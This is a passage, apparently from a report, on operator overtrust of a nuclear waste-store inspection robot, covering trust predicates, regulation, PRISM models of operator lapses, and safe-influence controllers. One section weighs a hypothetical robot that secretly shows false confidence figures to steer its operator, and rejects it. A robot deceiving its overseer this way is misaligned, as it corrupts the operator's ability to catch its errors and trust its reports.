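Salehi Fathabadi's *The Trust-Safety Divide* (2025) proposes the more ambitious approach of verifying trust properties alongside safety properties. Her premise is that mathematical proofs of safety don't make people trust a robot. For example, train operators who can't understand a control system's decisions may override it even though engineers have proved it safe, and the overrides can make the railway less safe.

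She suggests treating trustworthiness as a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a given action *a*, context *c* and user *u*:

$$\mathrm{TrustWorthy}(a,c,u) \equiv \mathrm{Explainable}(a,u_{\text{expertise}}) \wedge \mathrm{Predictable}(a,c_{\text{task}}) \wedge \mathrm{Safe}(a,c_{\text{constraints}})$$

An action is trustworthy exactly when someone with the user's expertise can understand the explanation for it, it is predictable given the task, and it is safe within the constraints of the setting. Each condition would get its own formal definition, based on behaviour that experiments have linked to trust. This approach usefully makes trustworthiness depend on the person and the task, so an explanation that satisfies a welding inspector might not satisfy a trainee.

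But a robot can satisfy the predicate even when its operator trusts it too much. Suppose the inspection robot gives a clear reason for every verdict, follows the same route and format every day, and never goes near a container or exceeds its movement limits. All three terms of the predicate are true, yet the operator may accept so many reports without checking them that the site misses its target.

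Meeting the predicate could make overtrust worse, because a clear reason can persuade people even when it is false, as it did in the simulated evacuation. A predictable robot may also give its operator fewer prompts to check it closely.

Salehi Fathabadi could reply that a wrong report isn't safe, so the third term would be false. That would save the definition, but engineers would then have to prove that the robot never misjudges a weld, and if they could do that, nobody would need the operator. They could instead define a report as safe if the operator is likely enough to catch any error in it. But then the third term would include the whole problem of overtrust, which explainability and predictability do nothing to solve.

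Salehi Fathabadi wants to prove that a system behaves in ways that justify trust, but she would build the predicate from behaviour that reliably produces trust. She would validate the method partly by asking whether it improves people's trust in robots. If "improves" means "raises", overtrust would count as a success. She does list how to formalise calibration as an open question.

For reliance, at least, part of the answer comes from rearranging the earlier formula for undetected errors. With *e* again as the robot's error rate, *m* as the share of errors that a check misses and *t* as the target, the share of reports that the operator can safely leave unchecked is at most

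$$a_{\max} = \frac{t/e - m}{1 - m}$$

If the target is at most 2 uncaught errors per 1,000 reports and checks miss one error in ten, the operator can skip 11% of reports when the robot is wrong 1 time in 100. If the robot is wrong about only 2 dry welds in 1,000, the operator can skip every dry-weld report. If it is wrong about 2 wet welds in 100, the operator must check every wet-weld report, and at higher error rates even checking them all would miss the target. Requiring operators to stay within the limit for each kind of weld would be a usable definition of calibrated reliance, assuming that, for each kind, errors are no more common in skipped reports than in checked ones. A proof about the robot alone cannot show that this requirement is met, because that depends on what operators do.

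### Which influence to forbid

A robot can't avoid influencing its operator, who will draw some conclusion even from a blank screen. So requirements have to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence.

Informing means giving the operator true information relevant to the decision, such as "the lens has been dirty since 10.40, and these twelve reports may be affected". Nudging means arranging the choices so that one is easier to choose or more noticeable, for example by putting the least certain reports at the top of the list, while still letting the operator start at the bottom. Manipulating means getting the operator to make a decision in a way they would object to if they found out, such as by faking a fault to make them pay attention.

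HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide to values in robot design, describes manipulation more broadly, as influence that is not fully transparent or not fully aligned with the person's own deliberation, and it treats nudging as one way to manipulate. Under that definition, an unexplained sort order would be manipulation. A more practical test for the control room is whether the influence would still work if the operator knew about it. Listing uncertain reports first passes this test, because telling operators about the order does no harm and probably helps. Faking faults fails it, since operators who knew about the fakes would stop responding to them as intended and would also doubt real faults.

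The hardest case is a robot that secretly steers the operator for the sake of safety. Suppose the designers notice that operators skip reports marked 95% and check those marked 70%, so they make the robot display 70% for everything. Operators would check more reports, and the store might well be safer for a while. A missed crack could harm other people, and that risk might seem to outweigh the operator's wish for honest figures.

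Even so, a safety case should not rely on this. The operator is there to catch the robot's mistakes, including mistakes about what needs attention, and can't do that if the robot secretly controls what the operator notices. False figures also hide which reports are doubtful. Experienced staff would probably work out eventually that 70% means nothing, and might then ignore all the figures.

The site also has an honest alternative, which is to openly require more checking. For instance, the employer could keep the "accept" button locked until the photograph has been on the screen for twenty seconds. HRI Value Compass raises the question of how much paternalism is appropriate, which is difficult to answer for a care robot that steers people for their own good. The operator at the waste store, however, is an employee with a duty to protect others, so the employer can require the extra checking.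 Planted errors are a reasonable exception to full openness. Operators shouldn't know which reports are planted, but they can know that some are and agree to it in advance. An alarm can also be loud and urgent without an immediate explanation, because training can explain it beforehand.

HRI Value Compass also reports a common concern that robots might serve the interests of the companies that make them. A supplier whose contract depends on satisfied customers has some reason to prefer a robot that rarely expresses doubt. A conduct requirement could state that the same photographs and readings must produce the same report, whoever is on shift and whatever that person accepted before. This would limit both the supplier's influence and the tailoring of messages to individuals. The requirement is harder to formalise than the rule about readings, because it compares two possible histories of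 the robot and ordinary temporal logic describes one at a time. But engineers can test it by replaying the same inspection under two operators' accounts.

Forbidding manipulation won't prevent all harmful influence. HRI Value Compass describes a study of a companion robot for people drinking alone, in which participants complied more with the robot's suggestions when it was engaging than when it tried to moderate their drinking. A robot can be engaging without lying or hiding its aims. True information can also do harm, as when an accurate record of 500 correct reports leads an operator to stop checking. Because the ban limits only the means of influence, the site also needs an outcome requirement to limit the effects.

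### What British nuclear guidance requires

Official rules contain many conduct and opportunity requirements relevant to influence, but far fewer outcome requirements. For a British waste store, the main rules are the safety assessment principles of the nuclear regulator, ONR. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise ONR, examined how well those principles would work for systems that use machine learning.

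Several of the principles concern what the operator can know and do. Displays should give sufficient, unambiguous information and conspicuous early warnings, and should support diagnosis. After a fast-acting fault, the plant should not need human intervention within 30 minutes. The report questions whether 30 minutes is still reasonable for a system with machine learning. The information requirements would matter at the waste store, but the time limit rarely would, because a wrong weld report isn't a fast-acting fault.

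Another principle is that designers should minimise how much a plant's safety depends on human action. The report points out that keeping a person as a backup for a machine-learning system may go against this principle, although it could help build confidence in the system. It also warns that operators may trust the new technology too much or too little, which makes existing methods of estimating human reliability harder to use. It concludes that the principles mostly still hold, but that the analyses that support them have become more uncertain. In practice, a site would probably have to propose its own limit on wrong reports accepted and defend it to inspectors.

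### What European law requires

A company that sells the same robot in the EU has to comply with EU law, although that law doesn't govern a British waste store. The most relevant text is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current version, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

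The AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but requiring people to be aware of the bias is a weak safeguard. Participants in the drone experiments knew that the robot could make mistakes, and most still deferred to it. A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning in the manual. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the law divides responsibility for the bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. It finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The word "effectively" in Article 14 may be more useful. Although the article gives no figure, an assessor could reasonably argue that people who accept most of a system's errors are not overseeing it effectively.

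Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the expected standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

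Even in 2028, Article 14 won't apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The European Union moved machinery to a group of products exempt from most of the Act and told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

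It's also unclear whether the robot's weld-judging software would count as high-risk. The amended Act defines a safety component partly as one intended to prevent or reduce risks, and its preamble excludes software meant solely to assist users. A supplier might describe the software as an aid to inspectors. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and a wrong report about a nuclear container could do that.

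The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes machines for nuclear installations only if compliance might undermine nuclear safety, so a robot would not be exempt just because it works in a waste store. Someone who remotely supervises an autonomous mobile machine must receive a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning, and alerts about dangerous situations. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives it orders. This protects people from collisions without depending much on the supervisor's vigilance, but it provides no similar backup for a wrong verdict on a weld.

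Some of the regulation's ergonomics requirements could conflict with each other. Designers should avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, but an operator who studies forty sets of photographs a shift has to concentrate a lot. Where relevant, autonomous machines should also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and explain what they are going to do and why. That could help someone working beside a robot, but given the Merced results, a designer who adds a face should test how it affects the operator's judgement.

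The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, deals mainly with physical injury to people who work near them. It is a natural reference for requirements on a factory robot arm, but not for requirements on the share of wrong reports that a remote operator accepts.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to an outcome requirement in a provision that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. The provision applies to control systems, and the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so lawyers could dispute whether the provision covers a mistaken belief about a weld. It also sets no rate that a trial could test. But people have followed machines that were wrong in so many experiments that a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable that an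 operator would accept a wrong report.

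## Checking requirements against a model of the operator

A trial can show whether operators accept too many wrong reports, but only after someone has built a robot and a display to test. Well before that, engineers can describe the robot and its operator mathematically, write the requirement in a formal language, and have software check whether the description meets it. This method, called model checking, makes designs easy to compare. However, engineers must put numbers on how the operator behaves, and the results can depend heavily on those numbers.

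### States and transitions

A model of this kind consists of states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of, such as "robot at container 12, report sent, photograph unopened". A transition is a step to another state, such as the operator opening the photograph. A model checker covers every possible path through the states, whereas a test follows only one. If a path breaks the requirement, the checker usually prints it so that engineers can see what went wrong. The number of states grows quickly with the number of facts tracked. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations, so modellers have to leave out most of the world.

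Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, modelled a robot much like the one in the waste store. It visits four points in a nuclear storage building, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. Model checking covered the controller's 209 states and showed that it never gets stuck. (The team also wrote software that regenerates part of the safety argument when the results change.)

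The operator appears in this model only as a source of commands, which the controller ignores when radiation is high. That would help when an operator takes over at the wrong moment. But the model doesn't represent whether the operator reads or believes the radiation figures, so it can't show how many wrong readings would go undetected.

Turning a requirement into a formula can also go wrong. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower mode. The formula they print instead requires that at some point the robot is in that mode while radiation is at warning level. A robot that stayed out of the slower mode for nine warnings and entered it on the tenth would satisfy the formula. A model checker can't detect this kind of mistake because it works only from the formula. A separate check of theirs does cover the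 response to every reading.

### Adding probabilities

Checking every path is too strict for a requirement that tolerates some human error, because there is always a path on which the operator misses every crack. Probabilistic model checking instead attaches a probability to each transition and calculates how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method back to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to verify programs that make random choices. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers and satellites, and other researchers have used it to study football tactics.

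PRISM is a widely used tool for this. It can check whether the probability of a failure is below a given limit, or calculate the probability itself. The simplest kind of model it accepts is a discrete-time Markov chain, which moves from state to state in steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

### An operator with two states

Suppose the inspection robot's operator is always either a checker or an accepter. A checker opens the photographs and catches nine errors in ten. An accepter approves the report without looking. After each report, a checker turns into an accepter with probability 0.05, perhaps because yet another weld was fine, and an accepter turns back into a checker with probability 0.01. In PRISM's language, the operator looks like this:

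```
dtmc
module operator
  accepting : bool init false;
  [] !accepting -> 0.05:(accepting'=true) + 0.95:(accepting'=false);
  []  accepting -> 0.01:(accepting'=false) + 0.99:(accepting'=true);
endmodule
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and each line with an arrow gives a condition followed by the possible next states and their probabilities.

In the long run, the two kinds of move must balance, so the share of accepters times 0.01 equals the share of checkers times 0.05. The share of accepters is therefore 0.05/0.06, or 83%. PRISM can calculate this directly, using the query for long-run probabilities described in PRISM's *Property Specification*. If the robot is wrong in 1 report in 100, the share of reports with undetected errors is

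0.01 × (0.83 + 0.17 × 0.1) = 0.0085

or 8.5 in 1,000, against a target of 2. The operator, who was supposed to cut the risk tenfold, cuts it by about 15%.

An operator who starts as a checker is an accepter after *n* reports with probability (5/6)(1 − 0.94ⁿ), which rises slowly towards 5/6. The 0.94 is 1 minus the sum of the two transition probabilities.

| Reports so far | Probability that the operator is accepting | Undetected errors per 1,000 reports |
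|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 14% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 38% | 4.5 |
| 40 | 76% | 7.9 |
| Long run | 83% | 8.5 |

The rate passes the target by the fourth report. If the model had one more variable to record an undetected error, PRISM could also calculate the chance of at least one undetected error during the first shift of 40 reports. That chance is about 20%, compared with 4% for an operator who checks everything.

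Engineers can use the model to test a design change, such as having the robot withhold its verdict until the operator has recorded one. An accepter could still type "sound" without looking, but having to type something may prompt a look. If this raises the probability of returning to checking from 0.01 to 0.20, the long-run share of accepters falls to 0.05/0.25, or 20%, and undetected errors fall to 2.8 per 1,000. This threefold improvement still misses the target. Meeting it would require raising the return probability to 0.40, or keeping it at 0.20 and halving the probability of lapsing.

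Even 2.8 may be too low, because people in the drone experiments often gave up an answer they had already recorded. If checkers defer to the robot on one in five of the cracks they spot, the figure rises to 4.2.

The chain's simplifications could also bias the answer in either direction. It has no memory, so an operator who has accepted everything for a year is as likely to start checking again as one who lapsed a minute ago, which seems too optimistic. But its lapses last 100 reports on average, or two and a half shifts, which may be too pessimistic if operators arrive each morning ready to check. If every shift starts with the operator checking, the original design lets through an average of 5.6 errors per 1,000 reports instead of 8.5.

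### A handover that worked 88% of the time

The numbers in that example are invented. *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2019) compared a PRISM model with a real robot and real people. The first version of the model was badly wrong.

In their scenario, BERT 2, a robot that is humanoid from the waist up, helps a person assemble a table. During a handover it picks up an object, holds it out and uses sensors to judge whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. It should let go only if all three readings are positive. The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory. The robot also had to keep hold of the object if the person wasn't ready, hand it over if they were, and start at a restricted speed.

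Webster and colleagues tested these requirements with a PRISM model of about 300 lines, a simulation that ran the robot's real control code with a simulated body and person, and an experiment in which ten volunteers each did ten handovers with the robot itself.

| | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM model, first version | almost 100% |
| Simulation, first version | 80% |
| Trials with volunteers | 88% |
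| Simulation, corrected | 87.8% |
| PRISM model, corrected | 88.0% |

The team treated each disagreement as a sign that a model, a requirement or a tool was wrong, and looked for the cause. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, which the PRISM model didn't include. The real robot dropped it too, but only 3 times in 100 grasps. In the volunteers' trials, 12 handovers failed. In two, the robot dropped the object; in seven, it failed to sense the person pulling; and in three, it lost track of the object and so couldn't tell that the person's hand was on it. The corrected simulation then produced a software crash, once in 500 runs, that hadn't occurred in the trials.

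Adding the measured sensor errors to the PRISM model made almost no difference at first. The modelled robot could keep reading its sensors until the readings were correct, so it nearly always succeeded. But the team had measured errors per handover, not per reading. When they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90%, and adding the drops and the crash lowered it to 88%.

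Webster and colleagues say that this agreement gives more confidence in the result than any one method could. That is true of the search for causes, which found real faults. The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had taken most of the failure rates in the corrected models from the same trials. In fact, anyone can get the PRISM answer by multiplying the separate success rates:

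0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.88

A better test would be to change something, such as the object's shape, predict the new success rate and then run new trials. Still, 88 successes in 100 are enough to conclude that the robot met the 60% requirement and missed the 95% one.

For other requirements, the verdict can depend on the method. The robot broke its speed restriction in 20 of 98 trials, but the PRISM model couldn't reveal this because it contained no speeds. The robot passed every simulated test of handing over the object when the person was ready, but failed 10 of 98 real ones. The simulation had counted the person as ready whenever the sensors indicated it, which hid the sensors' errors. A model of the waste store would have the same flaw if it counted an operator as having checked a weld whenever the photograph was open.

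PRISM also gave a probability of 1 that the robot never lets go when the person isn't ready. The trials couldn't test this, because the volunteers were always ready. In the corrected PRISM model, the situation in which the robot might fail hardly arises either, because the person always looks, holds and pulls correctly and the sensors never report readiness by mistake. Webster and colleagues modelled a fully reliable person because they wanted to study the robot's reliability in typical use. They note that others could change the probabilities to represent someone tired or bored. Such changes would be essential for the waste store, because a perfectly reliable operator would make the requirement on wrong reports trivially easy to meet.

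### Letting human factors specialists write the model

Psychologists and human factors engineers know the most about tired and bored operators, but few of them write PRISM code. Hendry's thesis, *Human-Robot Interaction in the Design and Verification of Robotic Systems* (2025), which the University of York received in May 2026, presents RoboScene, a notation designed to let them record what they know.

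*RoboScene* (Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) bases its notation on sequence diagrams, which many engineers already use. Each person or device has a vertical line, and arrows between the lines show messages in order. RoboScene adds waiting times, deadlines and a way to mark a person's decisions. A waiting time can be a range, since even trained people vary. A scenario can have separate diagrams for people with different traits, such as an attentive pilot and a tired one. Software rules translate the diagrams into a formal language, so that a model checker can examine them together with a model of the robot's software.

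Hendry and colleagues tried this on a drone that a search-and-rescue team uses in the Brecon Beacons in Wales. They started from an analysis by human factors specialists, which listed 121 tasks in a spreadsheet. They found gaps in the analysis while writing the diagrams, before any model checking. One task, setting the drone's return point, matched nothing the drone could do and turned out to belong to the handheld controller. The spreadsheet also didn't include how long people take to decide, so a human factors engineer supplied ranges.

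The team drew one diagram for an ideal operator, one for an operator under pressure, who reacts faster but may skip tasks, and one for a tired operator, who is slower. They then checked whether the drone would always finish searching an area within 170 time units of starting its flight plan. The model checker found a path that took at least 171. The check failed because the model set no limits on how long the drone's software could take to respond. After consulting experts, the team added those limits, and the check passed for all three diagrams.

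That result is useful, but it depends on the added limits, which somebody now has to verify on the real drone. The human times depend on an engineer's judgement, and Hendry and colleagues say those times need separate checking. The method shows whether the search can overrun, but not how often.

For the waste store, RoboScene would be well suited to checking the requirement that the operator has 60 seconds for each report. A diagram for an operator under pressure, with forty reports and ten minutes left, would fail immediately because it allows only 15 seconds per report. RoboScene would be less suited to gradual influence, because an operator's trait is fixed for the whole diagram. A tired operator is tired from the start, and an attentive operator doesn't become an accepter after 500 correct reports in a row.

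### Trust that changes with experience

In other models, the robot's conduct does change the person. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), trust is a state that the robot can't observe. It changes depending on whether the robot handles an incident successfully, and it affects whether the person takes over. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and estimates it from how well the robot and the person have performed.

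The same idea can be added to the model of the operator in the waste store. Suppose that a checker who catches the robot in an error becomes wary and checks every report, for 100 reports on average, before returning to normal. Experience still corrects overtrust very slowly when the robot is rarely wrong and the people who trust it most never check its reports. A checker catches an error in only 0.9% of reports and is more than five times as likely to lapse into accepting. In the long run, there are 5 accepters and 0.9 wary operators for every ordinary checker, so 72% of reports still go unchecked and undetected errors fall only from 8.5 to 7.5 per 1,000.

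The hidden state could also be the operator's attention. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe research that used probabilistic model checking on a system for managing the attentiveness of drivers who share control with an automated car. The calculation includes the uncertainty from the system's machine-learning parts. A site that used a camera to judge its operators' attention would also have to include the uncertainty from the camera software, which would sometimes misclassify a blank stare as careful reading.

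A model that includes the operator's physical condition soon becomes too complicated to examine exhaustively. *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, by Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, presents a model that includes aspects of human physiology and random variation in behaviour. The model suits statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations and gives an estimate with a known margin of error. This method allows a more detailed description of the operator, but estimating the probability of rare events, such as an operator missing two cracks in succession, may require very many runs.

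None of these models necessarily represents what the operator believes about the weld. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) presents a logic that might help. It defines trust by how probable an agent believes something to be, so a formula can include both trust and events in time. An engineer could use such a logic to require that whenever the operator is at least 95% sure that a weld is sound, it is sound at least 95% of the time. Somebody would still have to specify how the robot's reports change the operator's beliefs, which nobody knows for the waste store.

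### When the model of the person is wrong

A proof about a model doesn't apply to a real operator who behaves differently from the model. Webster and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that a PRISM module will ever capture the full complexity of human behaviour, and the two-state operator certainly doesn't. An assessor could fairly ask why a safety case should include a calculation whose most important inputs are guesses about a person.

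A model can use a range in place of each guess. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains how to give a transition a minimum and maximum probability, which is useful when the figures come from limited data. PRISM can then calculate the lowest and highest results possible within those ranges. Suppose a trial of the design that withholds the robot's verdict puts the probability of lapsing between 0.03 and 0.07, and the probability of returning between 0.15 and 0.25. Undetected errors then lie between 2.0 and 3.9 per 1,000. The site meets its target only if both probabilities are near the favourable ends of their ranges, so it has good reason not to claim that it does.

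Using ranges gives a vaguer answer or requires a bigger trial. Estimating a lapse probability of 0.05 to within 0.02 takes roughly 460 reports to an operator who is checking at the time, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Ranges can also make the computation much harder. Haddad and Pekergin note in *Using Stochastic Comparison for Efficient Model Checking of Uncertain Markov Chains* that checking such chains is NP-hard, so exact methods can become too slow to use on large models. That doesn't matter for a model with two states, but it might for one that includes the robot, the queue of reports and several operators. Ranges also don't help if the model's structure is wrong, for example because operators have a third habit that nobody thought of.

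A more cautious approach is to leave some of the operator's choices open and have the software find the most harmful ones. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) started from an established model of how people learn from rewards but left part of the person's behaviour unspecified. They treated the person and the robot as two players in a game and used PRISM to look for the robot's best strategy.

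A result that holds for the worst possible operator needs no assumptions about psychology, but it may be too pessimistic to use. The worst operator at the waste store accepts everything, so 10 errors per 1,000 reports get through, the same as with no operator. The engineers could prevent this by making the software require a check for some reports. But if the operator never checks otherwise, the software would have to require one for 89% of reports to meet the target. Even then, it can force the operator to open a photograph but not to look at it properly, so the result would again depend on an assumption about psychology.

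The remaining option is to fit the model to records of what people do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe researchers who used machine learning to extract patterns of behaviour from the records of diabetes patients with insulin pumps, and others who did the same with the logs of thousands of app users. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* started with a model of the user that exactly followed a log of activities from real-life experiments. It then left the order of the activities open, and finally let them overlap. The study verified the same four properties for each version, so an engineer could see whether a result depended on the user sticking to a routine.

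A new robot has no records yet to fit a model to. Records from an older robot may mislead, because a different display could change the probabilities the engineers want to know. A model fitted to everyone's records together describes an average operator, so it would be the same whether six operators each check one report in six, or one checks every report and the other five check none.

All of these replies leave some uncertainty about the person, so it is probably better to use the model to work out what must be true for the site to meet its target. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a variant called parametric model checking, which can show how a result depends on unknown quantities. For the two-state operator, this can be done by hand. If *p* is the probability that an operator who checks reports lapses into accepting them, and *r* is the probability that one who accepts them returns to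 checking, the share of reports that go unchecked is *p*/(*p* + *r*). The target allows at most one unchecked report in nine, so *r* must be at least 8*p*. The assumed ratio of *r* to *p* was four with the robot's verdict withheld, and one fifth in the original design. The original design therefore needs an enormous change in behaviour, even if real operators have more than two states, and a trial could measure the ratio.

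## Robot controllers that account for their effect on people

Engineers can use a model of the operator before deploying the robot. The robot can also run such a model itself, many times a second, to predict how a person will respond to each action it might take next. Most research on this concerns physical movement, where a person and a robot share a table, a road or a room and must avoid colliding. Collisions are easier to define and detect than an operator's mistaken belief about a weld, so this research is a good place to see how much assurance such a model can give.

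Suppose the inspection robot meets a repair worker in a narrow aisle between containers. A worst-case controller allows for anything the worker could physically do, including stepping in front of the robot, so it stops until the worker has gone, and if the worker is also waiting, neither moves. A controller that accounts for its own effect might predict that the worker will pass on the right if the robot pulls over to the left. Both get past sooner, but the robot has to stay safe if the worker does something else.

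### How SLIDE works

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), a method meant to let a robot influence a person only when it has a safe fallback. In the paper's example, a person and a robot arm each reach for one of four objects on a table (two mugs and two bottles) without being told the other's target.

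The method starts with a predictor, a neural network that takes in both hands' movements over the last second, the positions and types of the objects, and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It predicts several ways the person might move over the next second and gives each a probability. Because the robot's plan is one of the inputs, the prediction changes with the plan. For example, if the robot heads for a bottle, the person will probably go for a mug.

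The software then drops very unlikely possibilities, finds the range of reasonably likely movements for each one that remains, and combines these into the range the robot must allow for. On a scale where 20 covers everything the person could physically do, the combined range averaged about 8, compared with about 12.5 for a similar predictor that ignored the robot's plan. When the person was switching objects and was hardest to predict, SLIDE's range widened to almost 13, so the robot had to allow for much more movement.

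Next comes a reach-avoid game. The robot wins if it reaches an object without ever entering a failure state, which here means a collision. Its opponent is an imaginary person who does everything possible to make it lose, but only with movements inside the limits. The value of the game is

$$V(x_e)=\max\Big\{g(x_e),\ \min\Big\{l(x_e),\ \min_{u_R}\ \max_{u_H\in\mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)}V(x_e^+)\Big\}\Big\}$$

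where

- $x_e$ is the current state, made up of the arms' positions and speeds and the robot's current predictions about the person;
- $g(x_e)$ is above zero if the arms are colliding, and otherwise zero or below;
- $l(x_e)$ is zero or below if the robot has reached an object, and otherwise above zero;
- $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the next actions of the robot and the person;
- $\mathbf{u}_R$ is the robot's plan, and $\mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)$ is the set of actions the person may take given that plan;
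- $x_e^+$ is the state that follows.

The robot can win from any state where $V$ is zero or below. Suppose the arms are clear of each other ($g=-0.2$), the robot hasn't reached an object ($l=0.5$), and its best action leads to a state with value −0.1 even after the person's most harmful response. The smaller of 0.5 and −0.1 is −0.1, and the larger of −0.1 and −0.2 is −0.1, so $V$ is −0.1 and the robot can win. If that state's value were 0.3 instead, $V$ would be 0.3 and the robot couldn't win. During a collision $g$ is above zero, so $V$ is too, whatever the next state's value.

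A worst-case controller uses almost the same equation, but it lets its opponent do anything a human arm can do and leaves the predictions out of its state. SLIDE's equation does not require the robot to influence anyone, but the robot can win from more states by choosing plans that make the person's dangerous movements unlikely enough to fall outside the limits.

The state consists of 39 numbers, too many for an exact solution, so Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train the robot's policy against the imaginary opponent. Training took 61 hours, compared with 5 for the worst-case controller. In use, the robot makes a new prediction at every step. It can head for a bottle, detect that the person isn't giving way, and choose something else.

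### The tabletop experiment

Pandya and colleagues compared SLIDE with four other controllers in 1,000 simulated trials each. The unprotected controller moved toward an object without regard to the person. The safety-index controller calculated a danger score from the distance between the arms and how fast they were approaching each other, and acted to lower the score when it rose too high. The robust controller assumed the person would act in the worst possible way. The marginal controller worked like SLIDE, except that its predictor did not use the robot's plan. A trial counted as incomplete if the robot hadn't reached an object within 15 seconds.

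| Controller | Collided | Reached an object | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 |
| Safety index | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 |
| Robust | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 |
| Marginal | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 |

SLIDE was clearly the fastest, taking 27% less time than the robust controller and 24% less than the marginal one. It had a few more collisions than either. The difference could easily be chance, but there were too few collisions to show that SLIDE is equally safe. The results are consistent with SLIDE being slightly safer than the robust controller or colliding about twice as often.

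The robust controller ran out of time in only about 16 of 1,000 trials, and in the rest its caution mostly added a fraction of a second. In one run it held the arm back from all the objects until the person had moved away, whereas SLIDE went straight for the bottle the person wanted and the person switched to a mug. The robot's motors also made it stronger than the simulated person, which may have made it easier for the robot to get out of the way. A robot in a narrow aisle has less room to avoid a person, so assuming the worst could delay it much more.

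The safety-index result is weak evidence about that type of controller in general, because Pandya and colleagues tuned the index by hand and it sometimes required more than the motors could deliver. They expect a better index to bring the safety-index controller's performance close to the robust controller's.

The most important limitation is that the person was simulated by a program. The program estimated which object the robot was going for and switched its own target if both seemed to be after the same type. The same program had generated the predictor's training data, so the simulated person behaved much as SLIDE predicted.

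### What the guarantee covers

Under SLIDE's mathematics, a robot that plays the game perfectly will reach an object without a collision if it starts in a state where $V$ is zero or below and the person stays within the limits. But the learned policy only approximates perfect play, and a real person may exceed the limits.

The robust controller relies only on correct limits on what a person can physically do, not on a prediction of what they will do. It still collided in 14 trials. In some of these, the starting position may have been one from which no controller could have avoided a collision, and in others the learned policy may have made a mistake. The published collision rates don't separate the two. Verifying the learned value function would help to distinguish them, but Pandya and colleagues leave that to future work.

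Until someone does that, an assessor has a good reason for the design and a measured collision rate, but no proof about the software that would run on the robot. The measured rate is about 1 collision in 53 reaches (1.9%), and the true rate for this simulated person could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3%. At the measured rate, an arm that made 500 reaches in a shift would collide about ten times, which might be tolerable for a slow, padded arm but surely not for one carrying a cutting tool.

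Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that a robot can stay safe only with respect to its own model of the person. Their controller uses a safety index and, whenever the index is too high, restricts the robot to actions that should lower it with at least 99.7% probability. The 99.7% is the share of a bell curve that lies within three standard deviations of the average. The probability holds for a real person only if the robot's estimate of its own prediction errors is correct.

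The 99.7% also applies to each step separately. If the robot spent 100 steps close to somebody and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one action failing to lower the index could be as high as 26%. One such failure needn't cause a collision, but an assessor would be badly wrong to read 99.7% as the chance of getting through a whole shift safely.

Measured rates can mislead in the same way. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a related method with 21 people, who used their hands to move a figure on a screen and collect diamonds alongside a virtual robot. The paper reports 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps as a safety probability of 99.96%. Each time step lasted a tenth of a second, so there was a collision about every five minutes over 63 minutes of play.

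### When the predictor is wrong

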